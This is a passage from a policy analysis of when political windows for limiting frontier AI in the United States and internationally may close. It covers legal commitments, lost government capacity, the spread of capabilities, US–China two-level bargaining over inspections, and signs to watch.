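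A shock doesn't guarantee a limit on frontier AI. *The Study of Critical Junctures* treats contingency, the possibility of more than one outcome, as the key feature of critical junctures. Capoccia (2016), in *Critical junctures*, also discusses reforms that nearly succeed but fail. If a foreign government used AI in a major cyberattack, for example, Congress might respond by helping American developers move faster.

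### Closures that outlast elections

Voters can replace a president who vetoes limits or a committee chair who blocks them. Three other kinds of closure are harder to undo.

A government can bind itself legally by promising companies or other countries that it won't restrict an activity. Such a promise usually makes a later limit more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion to the owners of its nuclear plants, and it still closed them. A treaty or a long-term contract may bind several governments in a row. A law that freezes state AI rules for three years is less serious because it expires.

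**Lost state capacity.** In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions since the 1970s. Both parties have since controlled Congress, but neither has reopened it. If the government's AI evaluators left for private companies, a new administration could restore their budget in a year, but replacing their experience would take longer. Until then, the government would depend even more on what the companies told it.

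**Capability beyond control.** If developers publish a dangerous model's weights, no later law can recall the copies. Better algorithms can also make a capability harder to control, because they reduce the number of chips needed to train it. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips far more easily than one with 120. Because these causes are technical, the window can close even if nearly everyone supports the limit. Governments could still cap the largest training runs, which will continue to need big data centers.

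Of the three, only the spread of capability can be permanent, and it affects some limits much more than others. Once anyone can train a model with today's capabilities, a rule meant to keep those capabilities scarce has failed, but a cap on much larger models could still work.

### One closed window can block a treaty

An international limit needs support in more than one country. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes leaders as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must accept the result. Putnam calls the deals a country would accept its "win-set", and two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

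Suppose American and Chinese negotiators have agreed on a cap and are discussing how many times a year inspectors may visit each data center. The US Senate fears cheating and would accept no fewer than 12 visits, while China's leaders fear spying and would accept no more than 20, so any number from 12 to 20 would work. If AI companies persuade senators to insist on at least 18, a deal is still possible but harder to find. If China's military then persuades its leaders to accept no more than 10, there is no deal, even if the American side goes back to 12.

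The theory in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* covers informal approval as well as formal votes, so it can apply to China, where the military, the security services and senior officials might have to consent. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they would. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, because a leader who seems unable to accept more can demand better terms. A window for limiting AI may therefore look more closed than it is.

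Timing is much harder when two windows must be open at once. If each country would accept a pause in 30 percent of years, independently of the other, both would accept one in only 9 percent of years. A shock that alarmed both governments could open the two windows together. Chatham House, writing before the 2026 US–China dialogue, thought that durable international rules might come only from a crisis that made inaction clearly more damaging politically than cooperation. It also warned that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. An accident that each country blamed on the other could close both windows.

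The legal form of an agreement also matters. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, or 67 votes if every member votes, but the Democrats will have about 56 seats in January. A president can make some agreements without that vote, but the next president can leave them just as easily, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement.

### The ladder of limits in December 2026

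The judgments below apply to the United States, except for the international pause. They are rough, especially those in the column about accidents, because no AI accident has yet been severe enough to test them.

| Limit | In ordinary politics | After a severe accident | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Open | Open | The dispute over state laws |
| Emergency powers over single models | Possibly open | Open | Sixty senators and the president |
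| Licensing of all frontier training | Closed | Possibly open | The president and part of the industry |
| A cap on training | Closed | Uncertain | The president, the industry and fear of China |
| An international pause | Closed | Uncertain | Inspections, and the need for both countries to agree |
| A rollback | Closed for AI in general | Open for a single dangerous model | People and firms that rely on AI |

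Audits are the clearest case. Illinois has passed a law requiring them, both AI super PAC networks support some guardrails, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules. Congress could still fail to agree on a bill, but if it failed because of a dispute over preemption, that would not mean that opponents of audits had become too strong.

Members of both parties have sponsored emergency powers, though the sponsors disagree about the latest version of the FRONTIER Act. Licensing would be stricter for developers, who would need permission even when nobody had found an imminent danger.

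A training cap has no realistic chance of becoming law while Trump opposes such limits, since overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. His term ends in January 2029, and an election could remove this obstacle, but the industry would have had about two more years to grow. In the model, the industry's opposition would quadruple in that time if its power grows in proportion to its size, and double if its power grows with the square root of its size. A more sympathetic president could therefore face a Congress that is harder to persuade.

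The evidence on how much a shock could help a cap pass is weak. The attack on Hugging Face led to proposals for liability and a new caucus in the House, but Congress had passed no law in response by early December. That accident killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how Congress would react to one that did. The events of that summer also led OpenAI and Anthropic to speak in favor of slowing down, which suggests that an accident can divide a cap's opponents as well as strengthen its supporters.

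An international pause is further away. The US–China dialogue has produced a channel for reporting incidents and a principle about military decisions, but no limit on training. The channel could still help later, because governments that have already exchanged information about small accidents may find it easier to agree on what happened in a large one.

A general rollback of AI may already be impossible through ordinary politics because so many people and businesses use it. Withdrawing one model is much easier. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests, and customers can usually switch to another model, so a government that ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model would face far fewer opponents than one attempting a general rollback.

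### Signs that a window is closing

Growth in investment or in the number of AI users is not enough to show that a window is closing. Better signs would show that a particular limit has lost support or that its opponents have become harder to defeat:

- *Accidents of similar severity lead to weaker responses.* Researchers could record the strictest bill that reaches a vote within six months of each accident. A steady decline would suggest that the shock window is closing, although people might also simply have become used to accidents.
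- *Congress overrides state laws without putting federal rules in their place.* This would close the route by which audits and incident reporting have spread so far. A later Congress could reverse it, but would probably need 60 senators.
- *Companies that now support audits begin to oppose them.* The split in the industry is one of the main reasons that this window is open.
- *Public budgets come to depend on AI*, as state budgets came to depend on tobacco payments.
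- *Governments sign long-term promises not to restrict AI*, especially ones that would entitle companies to compensation.
- *Government evaluators lose staff or access faster than they can replace them.* The number of frontier models that officials test before release would be a simple measure.
- *Frontier training moves to secret or military sites.* Inspectors would find a cap harder to verify, and each government would have more reason to refuse them entry.
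- *Freely available models catch up with the leading ones.* A shorter gap means that governments have less time to act on a dangerous capability before it spreads.

Some of these signs may appear for other reasons. A company might oppose an audit bill because it is badly written, and evaluators might leave because another country's institute pays more. Several signs pointing the same way for the same limit would be much stronger evidence than any one of them.

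The last sign can leave little time to act. If freely available models trail the leading ones by 12 months, and a government needs six months to recognize a dangerous capability and nine more to pass a law, the capability will spread three months before the law takes effect. A government that already had emergency powers and could use them within a month would have five months to spare.
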